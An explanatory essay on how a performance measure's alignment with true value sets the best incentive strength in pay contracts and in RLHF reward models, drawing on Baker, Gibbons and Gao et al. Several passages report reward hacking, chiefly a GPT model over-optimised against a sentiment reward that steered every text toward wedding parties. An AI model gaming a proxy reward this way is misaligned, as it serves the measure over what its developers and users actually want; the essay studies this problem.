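# How the alignment of a performance measure with true value sets the best incentive strength, in pay contracts and in reward models

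## Paying for a measure and training on a proxy

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, to act on its behalf. Employers and employees are one example, and manufacturers and their suppliers are another. The principal usually cannot watch everything the agent does, and often cannot write what it cares about most into a contract. So it pays the agent based on a performance measure, such as sales or test scores, that outsiders can check but that may differ from what the principal values.

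Engineers who train AI systems face a similar problem. They cannot ask people to judge every answer a language model produces during training, so they build a second model to predict people's judgements and adjust the language model until the second model rates its answers highly. Researchers in both fields have broadly concluded that the less closely a measure tracks true value, the less one should rely on it.

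### The linear contract

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses the letter y for the agent's total contribution, meaning everything the principal cares about apart from the wage bill. Older models had called y "output", as though anyone could easily measure it. Gibbons assumes instead that no court could enforce a contract based on y. The parties can contract only on a performance measure p, say the number of units produced, and in the simplest contract pay rises in a straight line with it:

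w = s + b p

Here w is the wage, s is a fixed salary, and b is the incentive strength (also called the piece rate), which is how much pay rises for each extra unit of the measure.

The principal and the agent first sign the contract. The agent then chooses how much of each action to take, and the principal does not see these choices. Chance events follow, which the agent neither controls nor knows about when acting. Economists use "noise" to mean the variation these events cause in p. The actions and chance events together determine y and p. Both parties then see p, and the principal pays the agent.

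Economists usually assume that each further unit of effort is harder on the agent than the last. A convenient choice is to set the cost of effort a, in money terms, at ½a². A risk-neutral agent, who cares about the average wage and not its variability, chooses the effort that maximizes expected pay minus this cost. The agent will sign the contract only if that difference is at least as good as what the next best job would offer. This requirement is called the participation constraint.

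In the easiest case, one unit of effort produces one unit of value (y = a) and a court could enforce a contract on y. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to value and about a to the agent's cost, so the two parties together gain from more effort until a reaches 1. The surplus, value less effort cost, is then 1 − ½ = ½. This is the first-best, the outcome the parties would reach if the principal could observe and pay for exactly what it wanted. The linear contract achieves it with b = 1, because an agent on rate b chooses a = b. The agent then receives all of y, but the principal can recover the surplus by setting the salary at minus ½, in effect charging a fee for the job. An agent whose next best option is worth zero would still accept. The salary only divides the surplus, while its size depends on the incentive strength. With a risk-neutral agent, strong incentives therefore do no harm in themselves,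 and any reason for weakening them has to come from the measure.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Problems start when the measure p diverges from true value y. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Universities, for instance, hope professors will teach well but promote them for publishing, so a professor who responds to the rewards will neglect teaching. Kerr blamed much of this on a fascination with "objective" criteria and on organisations' emphasis on the visible parts of a job. Gibbons admits, with some embarrassment, that the classic agency model could not express the problem in Kerr's title, because its single variable y was both what the principal wanted and what the principal paid for.

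Gibbons repeats some newer cases that he had gathered earlier with George Baker and Kevin J. Murphy. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the firm. The retailer Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the shops across the state, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. The problem can also arise without cheating. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), which explains the work behind that year's economics prize, gives the example of teachers who may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking if their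 pay depends on test scores.

The Sears case fits one of Gibbons's examples. Suppose a mechanic does an amount a₁ of needed repairs and an amount a₂ of needless ones. Only the needed repairs have value, so y = a₁, but the measure counts both, so p = a₁ + a₂. (The example leaves out the harm that needless repairs surely do to a firm's reputation.) If effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂², a mechanic paid b per unit of p does b units of each.

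- At b = 1 the needed repairs are worth 1, but the effort costs ½ for the needed work and another ½ for the needless, so the surplus is zero.
- At b = 0 the mechanic has no reason to do anything, and the surplus is again zero.
- At b = ½ the surplus is ¼, better than at either end but only half of the first-best.

Where the best rate lies in general depends on how value and the measure each respond to the agent's actions.

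### Reward models

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt and draws one answer according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the technique, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text. They then ask people to choose the answer they prefer from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The base policy is the language model's behaviour before this last step.

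RLHF was central to the first ChatGPT. As of 2026 it is one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLHF still dominates where quality is a matter of preference and a program can't check it.

A reward model condenses comparisons into a single number for each answer. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards r₁ and r₂:

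P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

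The result is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality developers want. Lambert notes that even a reward model with almost no training error would at best correlate with how useful people find the answers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts what might be machine learning's closest counterpart to Kerr's cases. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI wanted a GPT language model to write cheerfully, but accidentally optimised it too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties happened to score extremely well, so the model came to steer its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

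### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize a proxy reward, and it leaves the language model unchanged. A developer draws n answers from the language model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 the reward model has no influence, and selection becomes stricter as n grows. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model over many rounds, adjusting its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make high-scoring answers more probable.

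Either way the policy ends up some distance from where it began. Researchers usually measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the optimised policy gives answer x the probability P(x) and the base policy gives it Q(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

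Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one long, and the base policy gives each half of the time. After optimisation, the policy gives the long answer 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave the long answer, the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the long answer had a base probability of only 1 in 100, always giving it would produce a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats. Divergence is therefore largest when optimisation makes the policy regularly give answers that the base policy almost never gave. Practitioners call divergence a distance, but it isn't one in the strict sense, because swapping P and Q in the 90% example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

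*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence of best-of-n from the base policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. Strictly, this is an upper limit, because tied scores can make the true divergence smaller. The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so a developer who wants to move far from the base policy using best-of-n must draw a great many samples.

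In reinforcement learning, developers commonly penalise the policy for moving away from the base policy. They maximise the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, where β is a number they choose. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base policy. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems use some such penalty as of 2026. Optimisation strength is the general term for how far developers move the policy from the base policy to raise the proxy reward. Raising n increases it and raising β reduces it.

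### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring how optimisation affects true quality would require a very large number of human judgements of answers, at every level of optimisation strength. To avoid this expense, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained much smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold reward, which played no part in the optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the small model's imitation of the large one to an ordinary reward model's imitation of far more complex human judgement.

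*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) still uses this design. It averages two gold reward models built on language models of 8 billion parameters, and trains proxies of between 1 and 2 billion. Borrowing from economics, it treats the policy as a firm and the proxy as the regulator from which the firm earns its reward. To check the gold reward, the researchers had two judge models from an unrelated family compare 444 pairs of answers, and the judges agreed with it on 85% and 86% of them. This is some reassurance, although it shows only that one kind of model agrees with another. A gold reward lets researchers measure exactly how far a proxy departs from a known standard, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not cover any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

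### Goodhart's law

Kerr's professors and Christiano's wedding parties both illustrate Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Several mechanisms can produce this effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a proxy also selects for its error, so that true value falls short of what the proxy promises. In extremal Goodhart, the link between proxy and value changes in the unusual region to which optimisation leads. (The other two, causal and adversarial Goodhart, concern interventions that break the link and other agents who exploit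 it.)

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that recruits on height alone. Taller candidates tend to play better, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best player, because height is only one part of playing well. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of the extremal form. Longer answers may well be better within the range that people compared, and a reward model trained on those comparisons may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. Optimisation then leads to answers far longer than any in the comparisons, at lengths where adding more no longer improves them.

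An imperfect measure can still be useful. An employer who sets b to zero gives up whatever the measure could have done to direct effort, and so does a developer who leaves the base policy unchanged. But pushing as hard as possible on the measure led to needless repairs at Sears and to text about weddings from OpenAI's model. Both the employer and the developer therefore have to decide how hard to push on an imperfect measure.

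## Why a poorly aligned measure calls for weaker incentives

A piece rate rewards everything that raises the measure. Sears could not pay its mechanics more for needed repairs without also paying them more for needless ones. The best rate is therefore a compromise, which economists have derived from two models. In one, the agent supplies a single kind of effort, whose usefulness varies with circumstances, and in the other, several kinds at once. Both versions below assume a risk-neutral agent, so they leave out most people's dislike of uncertain pay, which is a separate reason for weak incentives.

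### An agent who knows when the measure is easy to raise

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's objective will generally miss the first-best, even when the agent is risk-neutral. In this model, the agent signs the contract, then learns the state of the world (the circumstances that determine how much effort will achieve), and then decides how hard to work. A salesperson, for instance, finds out which customers are easy to persuade before choosing whom to call. The principal never learns the state, but the agent knows it when acting and so can exploit variation between states rather than facing it as noise.

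The marginal product of an action is the change in value, or in the measure, that a little more of the action causes. Let V be the marginal product of effort for value and P its marginal product for the measure, both of which depend on the state. Effort e costs ½e², as before. At a piece rate of b, one more unit of effort earns the agent bP and costs about e, so the agent works until

e = bP

The agent works hardest in the states where the measure responds most, whether or not value does. This effort produces value of V × bP at a cost of ½b²P². Writing E for the average over states, the expected surplus is

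b E[VP] − ½b² E[P²]

A small increase in b adds value at the rate E[VP] and cost at the rate b E[P²]. The surplus is greatest where the two are equal:

b* = E[VP] / E[P²]

This is the slope of a regression through the origin, the straight line through zero that best predicts V from P. If the principal could see the state and dictate effort, it would choose e = V. The agent supplies bP instead, and the surplus lost in that state is ½(V − bP)². The best piece rate is therefore the b that minimises the average squared distance between bP and V. The line passes through zero because the agent makes no effort in a state where effort leaves the measure unchanged.

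Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, a unit of effort adds 5 to value and 10 to the measure. In the other, it adds 10 to value and 5 to the measure. The agent therefore has the stronger incentive in the state where effort adds less value. VP is 50 in both states, and P² averages (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5, so the best rate is 50/62.5 = 0.8. At that rate, the agent supplies 8 units of effort in the first state, where 5 would be ideal, and 4 in the second, where 10 would be ideal. Value averages 40 and cost averages 20, which leaves a surplus of 20, compared with 18.75 at a rate of 1 and a first-best surplus of 31.25.

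The correlation between V and P in this example is −1, the lowest possible, and yet the principal should pay a fairly strong incentive. To see why, choose units in which V and P each average 1. (Changing the units of the measure changes b in proportion and has no other effect.) Let σV and σP be their standard deviations across states and ρ their correlation. The average of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the averages, so E[VP] = ρσVσP + 1 and E[P²] = σP² + 1. The best rate becomes

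b* = (ρσVσP + 1) / (σP² + 1)

In these units the marginal products in the example are ⅔ and 4/3, both standard deviations are ⅓, and b* = (1 − 1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.8 again. The 1 in the numerator is there because effort raises both value and the measure on average. The correlation describes only how V and P vary around those averages, so it can reduce the rate to zero only if they vary enough for ρσVσP to reach −1.

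Because σP² is in the denominator, variation in P can lower the best incentive strength even when it is unrelated to value. Consider a company that pays a researcher for patents. A week's work is worth 1 to the company on any project, but it adds 1.8 to the patent measure on a project where patents come easily and only 0.2 on one where they are hard to get. The two kinds are equally common, and the researcher knows which is which. Since σV is zero and σP² is 0.64, b* = 1/1.64, or about 0.61. Even at this rate, the researcher puts 1.10 units of effort into an easy project and 0.12 into a hard one, while the company would like 1 in each. The surplus is 61% of the first-best, compared with 36% at a rate of 1.

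A perfect correlation doesn't guarantee a perfect measure either. Suppose V is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, while P is 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation is +1, but the measure understates how much the states differ. The best rate is 1.2, which is higher than it would be if the contract could pay for value itself, and it achieves 90% of the first-best. So "weaker incentives for worse measures" is only a rough summary of Baker's formula.

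### What the agent's knowledge costs, and paying for effort as well

The distortion in the patents example arises only because the researcher can tell easy projects from hard ones. A researcher who could not would expect each week to add 1 to the measure, and at a rate of 1 would supply the ideal effort on every project. In the example with a correlation of −1, the principal would do better to keep the agent from learning the state. An uninformed agent would supply 7.5 units of effort at a rate of 1, for an average surplus of about 28, compared with 20 for an informed agent.

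An agent's knowledge of the state can also raise the surplus, if the measure leads the agent to use it roughly as the principal would. Suppose V is 0 when P is 0.5, and 2 when P is 1.5. An informed agent then produces a surplus of 0.9 and an uninformed one only 0.5, because the informed agent works harder in the state where effort has value.

The principal can do better still if it can observe effort and write it into the contract. Suppose it pays b₁ for each unit of effort and b₂ for each unit of the measure, while the state remains the agent's secret. The agent then chooses e = b₁ + b₂P. This is a regression line with an intercept, no longer tied to the origin, and its best slope is the ordinary regression coefficient:

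b₂ = ρσV / σP

In units where V and P average 1, the payment for effort is b₁ = 1 − b₂. Because this payment sets the average level of work, the measure is needed only to guide when the agent works more and when less. The correlation ρ is the right statistic for that purpose. If ρ is zero, the company should ignore patents and pay the researcher for effort alone. If ρ is negative, the company should charge the researcher for patents.

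In the original units of the two-state example, the best contract pays 15 per unit of effort and deducts 1 per unit of the measure. The agent supplies 15 − 10 = 5 units of effort in one state and 15 − 5 = 10 in the other, which is the first-best. A correlation of −1 is as useful as a correlation of +1 once the principal can pay for effort separately. More generally, the surplus is ½(1 + ρ²σV²), compared with ½(1 + σV²) at the first-best, so the contract captures a share ρ² of the benefit from adapting effort to the state.

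*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) applies Baker's formula to a manager who divides a fixed resource between two goals, such as profit and environmental impact, and who knows more than the owners about where it will do most good. Pay depends on a separate measure of each goal. The pay rate on each measure again rises with ρσVσP, and the denominator is again σP² + 1. The 1 in Baker's numerator drops out because whatever the manager gives to one goal comes from the other, so the average effects cancel. The pay rate on the other measure replaces the 1.

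A badly measured goal therefore gets a weak incentive, and the manager tends to neglect it. Chaigneau and Sahuguet propose hiring someone who personally cares about that goal more than the owners do. Suppose that all the standard deviations are 1, that the correlation is 0.9 for profit and 0.1 for environmental impact, and that the cost parameters for departing from the preferred split are 1 for both manager and owners. By the paper's formulas, a manager who shares the owners' preferences should receive rates of about 0.32 on profit and 0.18 on the environment. For the manager the owners would ideally hire, the rates are further apart, at 0.35 and 0.15. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) also find that a bias towards the worse-measured activity may be optimal. In both papers the incentive on a poor measure stays weak, but the choice of manager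 partly makes up for it.

### Several tasks and the angle between two vectors

In the other model there is no secret state. The agent chooses how much to do of several tasks, a₁, a₂ and so on, and each task has its own marginal products. With two tasks, and leaving out noise, which does not affect a risk-neutral agent's choices, Gibbons writes

y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

f₁ and f₂ are the marginal products of value, and g₁ and g₂ are those of the measure. Each pair forms a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. The length of f, written |f|, is the square root of f₁² + f₂². The dot product f·g is f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, which equals |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

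This cosine is the measure's alignment with value. The measure is distorted to the extent that g points in a different direction from f. Its scale is the length of g relative to f, so a measure with a large scale responds strongly to the agent's actions overall, compared with value.

Suppose that the cost of effort is ½a₁² + ½a₂², which makes the tasks equally costly and means that doing more of one does not make the other harder. An agent on rate b does bg₁ of the first task and bg₂ of the other, or a = bg for short. Value is then b f·g and the cost of effort is ½b²|g|², so

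surplus = b f·g − ½b²|g|²

This has the same shape as the surplus in Baker's model, and the same step gives the best rate:

b* = f·g / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

If the lengths stay fixed, the best rate falls in proportion to the cosine as the two arrows move apart. Putting b* back into the surplus gives ½|f|²cos²θ. First-best effort, a = f, gives ½|f|², so a contract on the measure achieves a share cos²θ of the first-best surplus. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, proposes this squared cosine as an index of how well a measure serves the principal, and credits the cosine to two papers by Baker, from 2000 and 2002. The squared cosine has the advantage of being a share of money. At an angle of 45 degrees, for example, the principal loses half of the first-best surplus.

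A risk-neutral agent who could buy the business would keep everything it earns and work at the first-best level, with no need for a performance measure. But Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, argues that V may be only one manager's contribution to the firm's value, which nobody can separate from the rest of the firm and sell.

### Paying too much

The lecture notes *EC 2010B* (Powell, 2018) treat the problem geometrically. The first-best effort is the point at the tip of f. The principal cannot reach it by varying b, because every value of b produces an effort on the line from the origin in the direction of g. The lost surplus is half the squared distance between the agent's effort and the first-best point, so the principal should pick the point on the line nearest to the first-best. That point is the foot of the perpendicular from the first-best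 point to the line.

The picture also shows how much surplus is lost when the rate is too high. With no incentive, effort is at the origin and the surplus is zero. At twice the best rate, effort lies as far beyond the foot of the perpendicular as the origin lies before it. The two points are equally far from the first-best, so the surplus at 2b* is also zero. The agent produces a good deal of value, but the effort costs as much as that value is worth. Beyond 2b*, the principal would be better off with a flat salary. Small errors matter much less, because a rate 20% above or below b* loses only 4% of the surplus that the measure could deliver.

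If a principal ignores direction and sets b = |f|/|g|, which corrects only for scale, the agent's total effort, measured as the length of a, is the same as in the first-best, but it is divided wrongly between the tasks. The surplus is then |f|²(cos θ − ½), which is negative when the angle exceeds 60 degrees. The agent's effort and the first-best effort can be drawn as two arrows of equal length from the origin. At 60 degrees, their tips and the origin form an equilateral triangle, so the agent's effort is as far from the first-best as no effort would be.

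| Angle θ | Best rate, as a multiple of \|f\|/\|g\| | Surplus at the best rate, % of first-best | Surplus at the rate \|f\|/\|g\|, % of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 75 | 73 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50 | 41 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 7 | −48 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0 | −100 |

At 30 degrees, a principal who ignores alignment when setting the rate loses almost nothing. At 75 degrees, the same choice would destroy nearly half as much surplus as a perfect contract could create, while a weak incentive on the same measure would still create a little. Adjusting the rate for alignment therefore matters most when the measure is poorly aligned, which is also when there is least to gain from using it.

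### Tasks that do harm

Suppose each needless repair in the Sears example costs the firm h in lost reputation, so that f = (1, −h), while the measure still counts both kinds of repair equally, g = (1, 1). The best rate is then (1 − h)/2. As h rises from 0 to ½, the best rate falls from ½ to ¼ and the surplus falls from ¼ to 1/16. When h reaches 1, the arrows are at right angles and the best rate is zero. If h is above 1, the formula gives a negative rate, but mechanics cannot do a negative number of repairs, so the firm can do no better than pay a flat salary.

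Powell describes a similar case, where a salesperson can make "earnest" or "shady" efforts. Both bring in sales, but customers tend to return what they bought from a shady seller. If shady selling is easy enough, the shop should pay no commission. Powell suggests that this may explain why so many employees have no performance pay, which a model with only one kind of effort can rarely explain. Powell also repeats an example from Kerr's article about orphanage managers. Their budgets and prestige depended largely on how many children they housed, and they often turned down adoptions for inappropriate reasons.

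A principal that can detect a harmful task without measuring it precisely can instead forbid it. If Sears could have stopped all needless repairs with a heavy enough penalty, the measure would in effect have become g = (1, 0), in the same direction as the value of the remaining work, and the best rate would have risen to 1. Alignment therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the measure.

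### Alignment and scale

The best rate is a poor guide to how good a measure is. Suppose a teacher can spend effort on test skills and on creativity. The school values both equally, so f = (1, 1), but test scores reflect only test skills, so g = (1, 0). For the mechanic whose needless repairs do no harm, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). These are the same two vectors with their roles swapped, so in both cases the angle between them is 45 degrees and the best contract achieves half of the first-best.

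The best rates nevertheless differ. For the teacher, f·g = 1 and |g|² = 1, so b* = 1. The teacher does the ideal amount of work on test skills and none on creativity, for a surplus of ½ out of a possible 1. Cutting the rate would only reduce the useful work. (This assumes that teaching for the test leaves the teacher with just as much energy for creative work, which is doubtful.) For the mechanic, f·g is again 1 but |g|² = 2, which gives the rate of ½ found earlier. The lower rate makes sense here because it reduces the effort wasted on useless work. Both measures lose half of the possible surplus, but only the mechanic's calls for a rate below 1, because it includes something worthless, whereas the teacher's just leaves out something valuable.

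The two rates differ only because of scale. The cosine is 1/√2 for both jobs, but the ratio |f|/|g| is √2 for the teacher and 1/√2 for the mechanic, and multiplying each ratio by the cosine gives rates of 1 and ½. Even a change of units would alter the rate: if a firm counted half-repairs instead of repairs, g would double and b* would halve, but mechanics' pay, work and surplus would stay the same. So a poorly aligned measure calls for a lower rate only when the measures being compared have the same scale.

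The effort a contract induces is a better yardstick because it does not depend on the measure's units. At the best rate, the agent's effort has length b*|g| = |f|cos θ, compared with a first-best length of |f|. The teacher and the mechanic should therefore both work at 71% of the first-best level. This fraction equals cos θ whatever the measure's scale, so the principal should induce less effort when the measure is poorly aligned.

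Alignment depends on how the agent's actions affect both the measure and true value, so a principal cannot infer it from past results. Gibbons, following Baker, warns against assuming that a measure is good because it correlates highly with value. A division's accounting earnings and its company's stock price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones. Paying managers for earnings would therefore encourage them to neglect the long run, however high the correlation.

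### States as tasks

Baker's model and the vector model are the same model. An agent who learns the state before acting in effect chooses how much effort to make in each state, so each state can count as a separate task. The only adjustment is for how often each state occurs, since effort in a rare state adds little to average value and average cost. The two models match exactly if we multiply the marginal products and the effort in each state by the square root of that state's probability. Then f·g equals E[VP], |g|² equals E[P²], and the average cost of effort is half the squared length of a, so the vector formula for b* becomes Baker's.

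The angle between the vectors makes the example with a correlation of −1 less strange. Its vectors are (5, 10) and (10, 5), each multiplied by the square root of ½. The cosine of the angle between them is 50/62.5 = 0.8, so the angle is about 37 degrees. The contract should achieve 0.8² = 64% of the first-best surplus, which matches the 20 out of 31.25 in the example. Since the vectors are equally long, the best rate equals the cosine, 0.8.

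The difference between the teacher and the mechanic also arises across states. The researcher who earns a bonus for patents is like the mechanic, because the measure varies where value does not. If instead a week's work were worth 1.8 on some projects and 0.2 on others, and the company paid by the week regardless, the researcher would work equally hard on everything. The two vectors have swapped places, so the angle is still about 39 degrees and the contract still achieves 61% of the first-best. But the best rate is 1 when pay is by the week and 0.61 when it is by the patent.

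In Baker's units, where V and P each average 1, the alignment is

cos θ = (ρσVσP + 1) / √[(σV² + 1)(σP² + 1)]

Unlike the cosine, a correlation subtracts the averages of V and P before comparing them. So a measure with a correlation of −1 can still deliver 64% of the first-best, and one with a correlation of +1 can fall a tenth short of it. The two statistics are close only when the averages are small compared with the variation around them, so that more effort is about as likely to reduce value, or the measure, as to raise it.

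## Noise as a separate reason for weaker incentives, and the evidence from firms

Most people dislike uncertain pay, and a performance measure that depends partly on luck makes pay uncertain. Economists studied this reason for weak incentives long before they modeled cases like Kerr's professors. The classic agency model assumes that a court can enforce a contract on value itself, so the measure has no distortion and its only flaw is noise.

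### The cost of risky pay

In the version that Gibbons presents, value is y = a + ε, where a is effort and ε is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The principal pays w = s + by. If the noise follows a bell curve and the agent's dislike of risk doesn't change with wealth, the agent values uncertain pay at its average minus

½ × risk aversion × variance of pay

Risk aversion here is a number that is zero for a risk-neutral agent and higher the more an agent dislikes uncertainty. The agent's pay includes the noise multiplied by b, so the variance of pay is b²σ² and the agent bears a cost of ½ × risk aversion × b²σ². The principal has to cover this cost in the salary, or the agent will turn the job down.

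Let c″ be the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises (it equals 1 when effort costs ½a²). A small increase in b raises effort by 1/c″ for each unit of b. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to value and b to the agent's effort cost, a net gain of 1 − b. The cost of risk meanwhile grows at the rate risk aversion × bσ². The surplus is greatest where the gain and the extra risk cost are equal:

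b* = 1 / (1 + risk aversion × σ²c″)

An agent should receive the full rate of 1 if they are risk-neutral or if luck doesn't affect their results. Otherwise, the rate falls as risk aversion or noise increases. It also falls as c″ increases, because when extra effort quickly becomes harder, a higher rate exposes the agent to more risk but adds little effort.

Suppose that risk aversion, σ² and c″ are all 1. The best rate is then ½, which gives a surplus of ¼, while a rate of 1 leaves no surplus. These numbers are the same as for the Sears mechanic whose needless repairs did no harm. No effort is wasted here, but at a rate of b the risk lowers the surplus by ½b², the same amount that the mechanic wasted on needless work.

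### Two factors in one formula

Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, adds both noise and risk aversion to the vector model. The measure becomes p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ, where the noise φ has variance σ². Thiele lets agents find some tasks easier than others, but if all tasks are equally costly, as before, the surplus is

b f·g − ½b²|g|² − ½ × risk aversion × b²σ²

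and the best rate is

b* = (|f|/|g|) cos θ × |g|² / (|g|² + risk aversion × σ²)

The first part is the rate for a risk-neutral agent, which depends on scale and alignment. The second part is a fraction that equals 1 when the agent is risk-neutral and shrinks as noise or risk aversion grows. Misalignment and noise therefore lower the rate separately. Random variation in value itself does not appear in the formula, because the agent's pay does not depend on value and the principal is risk-neutral.

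Noise matters only relative to how strongly the measure responds to the agent. For the teacher, f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), and for the mechanic, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). If risk aversion × σ² is 1 for both, noise lowers the teacher's best rate by half, from 1 to ½, but the mechanic's by only a third, from ½ to ⅓, because the mechanic's measure responds to two tasks and so |g|² is 2 instead of 1. Thiele calls |g|²/σ² the signal-to-noise ratio. It does not depend on the measure's units, since counting half-repairs instead of repairs would quadruple both |g|² and σ².

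At the best rate, the contract achieves a share of the first-best surplus equal to cos²θ multiplied by the noise fraction. A measure that is perfectly aligned with value but has a noise fraction of ½ therefore achieves half of the first-best surplus, as does a noiseless measure at 45 degrees to value. But if both measures have the same scale as value, the best rate is 0.5 for the noisy measure and 0.71 for the distorted one.

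In a job with only one task, the principal can choose the measure with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. Thiele shows that this rule can fail when the job has several tasks, although it still works if all the measures point in the same direction. A perfectly precise measure at 75 degrees to value can deliver at most 7% of the first-best, so the rough but well-aligned measure in the last example would be a far better choice.

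Noise acts like one more task that raises the measure and adds nothing to value. In the mechanic's example, if we add a third entry to each vector, zero in f and the square root of risk aversion × σ² in g, the noiseless formula gives exactly the same rate and surplus as the noisy one. We therefore cannot tell from a low piece rate alone whether a firm faces noise or distortion.

### What the agent knows when acting

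Noise and distortion differ in timing. Noise arises after the agent has acted, whereas the agent in Baker's model learns the state before acting. If a measure responds more to effort on some occasions than on others, the variation distorts effort when the agent can tell in advance which occasions those are. Otherwise, the agent works equally hard on every occasion, and the variation only makes pay risky.

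In the patents example, the difference between easy and hard projects is distortion because the researcher can tell them apart, and it causes a loss even if the researcher does not mind risk. If the researcher could not tell them apart, the same difference would be noise and would matter only if the researcher disliked risk. Whether a reward model's errors are distortion or noise likewise depends on whether the policy can distinguish the cases where they occur.

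The agent must also be able to exploit what it knows. Suppose a car salesperson learns in January that a new factory will bring ten extra buyers to town, whatever the sales staff do. This news could distort effort under a contract with a threshold, but not under a linear contract, because it does not change what the salesperson earns from selling one more car. According to Gibbons, the economist James Mirrlees proved in 1974 that a contract with two wage levels, one above a threshold of performance and a lower one below it, can do better than the best linear contract. But Mirrlees assumed that the agent acts only once. An agent who works day by day and sees the results so far would stop trying after passing the threshold. In 1987, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a linear contract can be the best one for an agent who acts repeatedly, under quite strong assumptions.

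Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2007), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, divide risk in much the same way. Uncontrollable risk comes from factors beyond the employee's control or knowledge, and corresponds to noise. Controllable risk comes from circumstances that the employee discovers after signing the contract and can act on. Gibbs and colleagues also separate two kinds of gaming. They reserve the word "distortion" for cases where the contract gives the wrong weight to parts of the job, which anyone could see when it was signed. Manipulation relies on something the employee learns later and the employer does not know. By the timing test, both are distortion in the broader sense, because the employee knows which actions the measure will reward. An employer can correct a predictable imbalance in advance, but can respond to manipulation only afterwards, for example by refusing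 a promotion.

### High correlation without alignment

Timing also explains why a measure's past correlation with value can mislead. In the example of a division's earnings and its company's stock price, earnings are p = a₁ + φ and the stock price is y = a₁ + a₂ + ε, where a₂ stands for the long-run actions that earnings miss. Managers on the same contract choose the same actions every year, so their actions don't cause either figure to vary, and all of the correlation between the two comes from the noise terms φ and ε.

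If the business cycle adds a shock with variance 9 to both earnings and the stock price, and each also has its own shock with variance 1, their correlation is 0.9. The cosine is 0.71, so paying for earnings would achieve only half of the first-best, even with risk-neutral managers. If earnings responded only to actions that did nothing for the stock price, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the cosine would be zero and the contract would be useless. Conversely, if p = a + φ and y = a + ε, with independent noise terms, the correlation is zero, yet a risk-neutral agent paid on p would do exactly what the principal wants. Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise.

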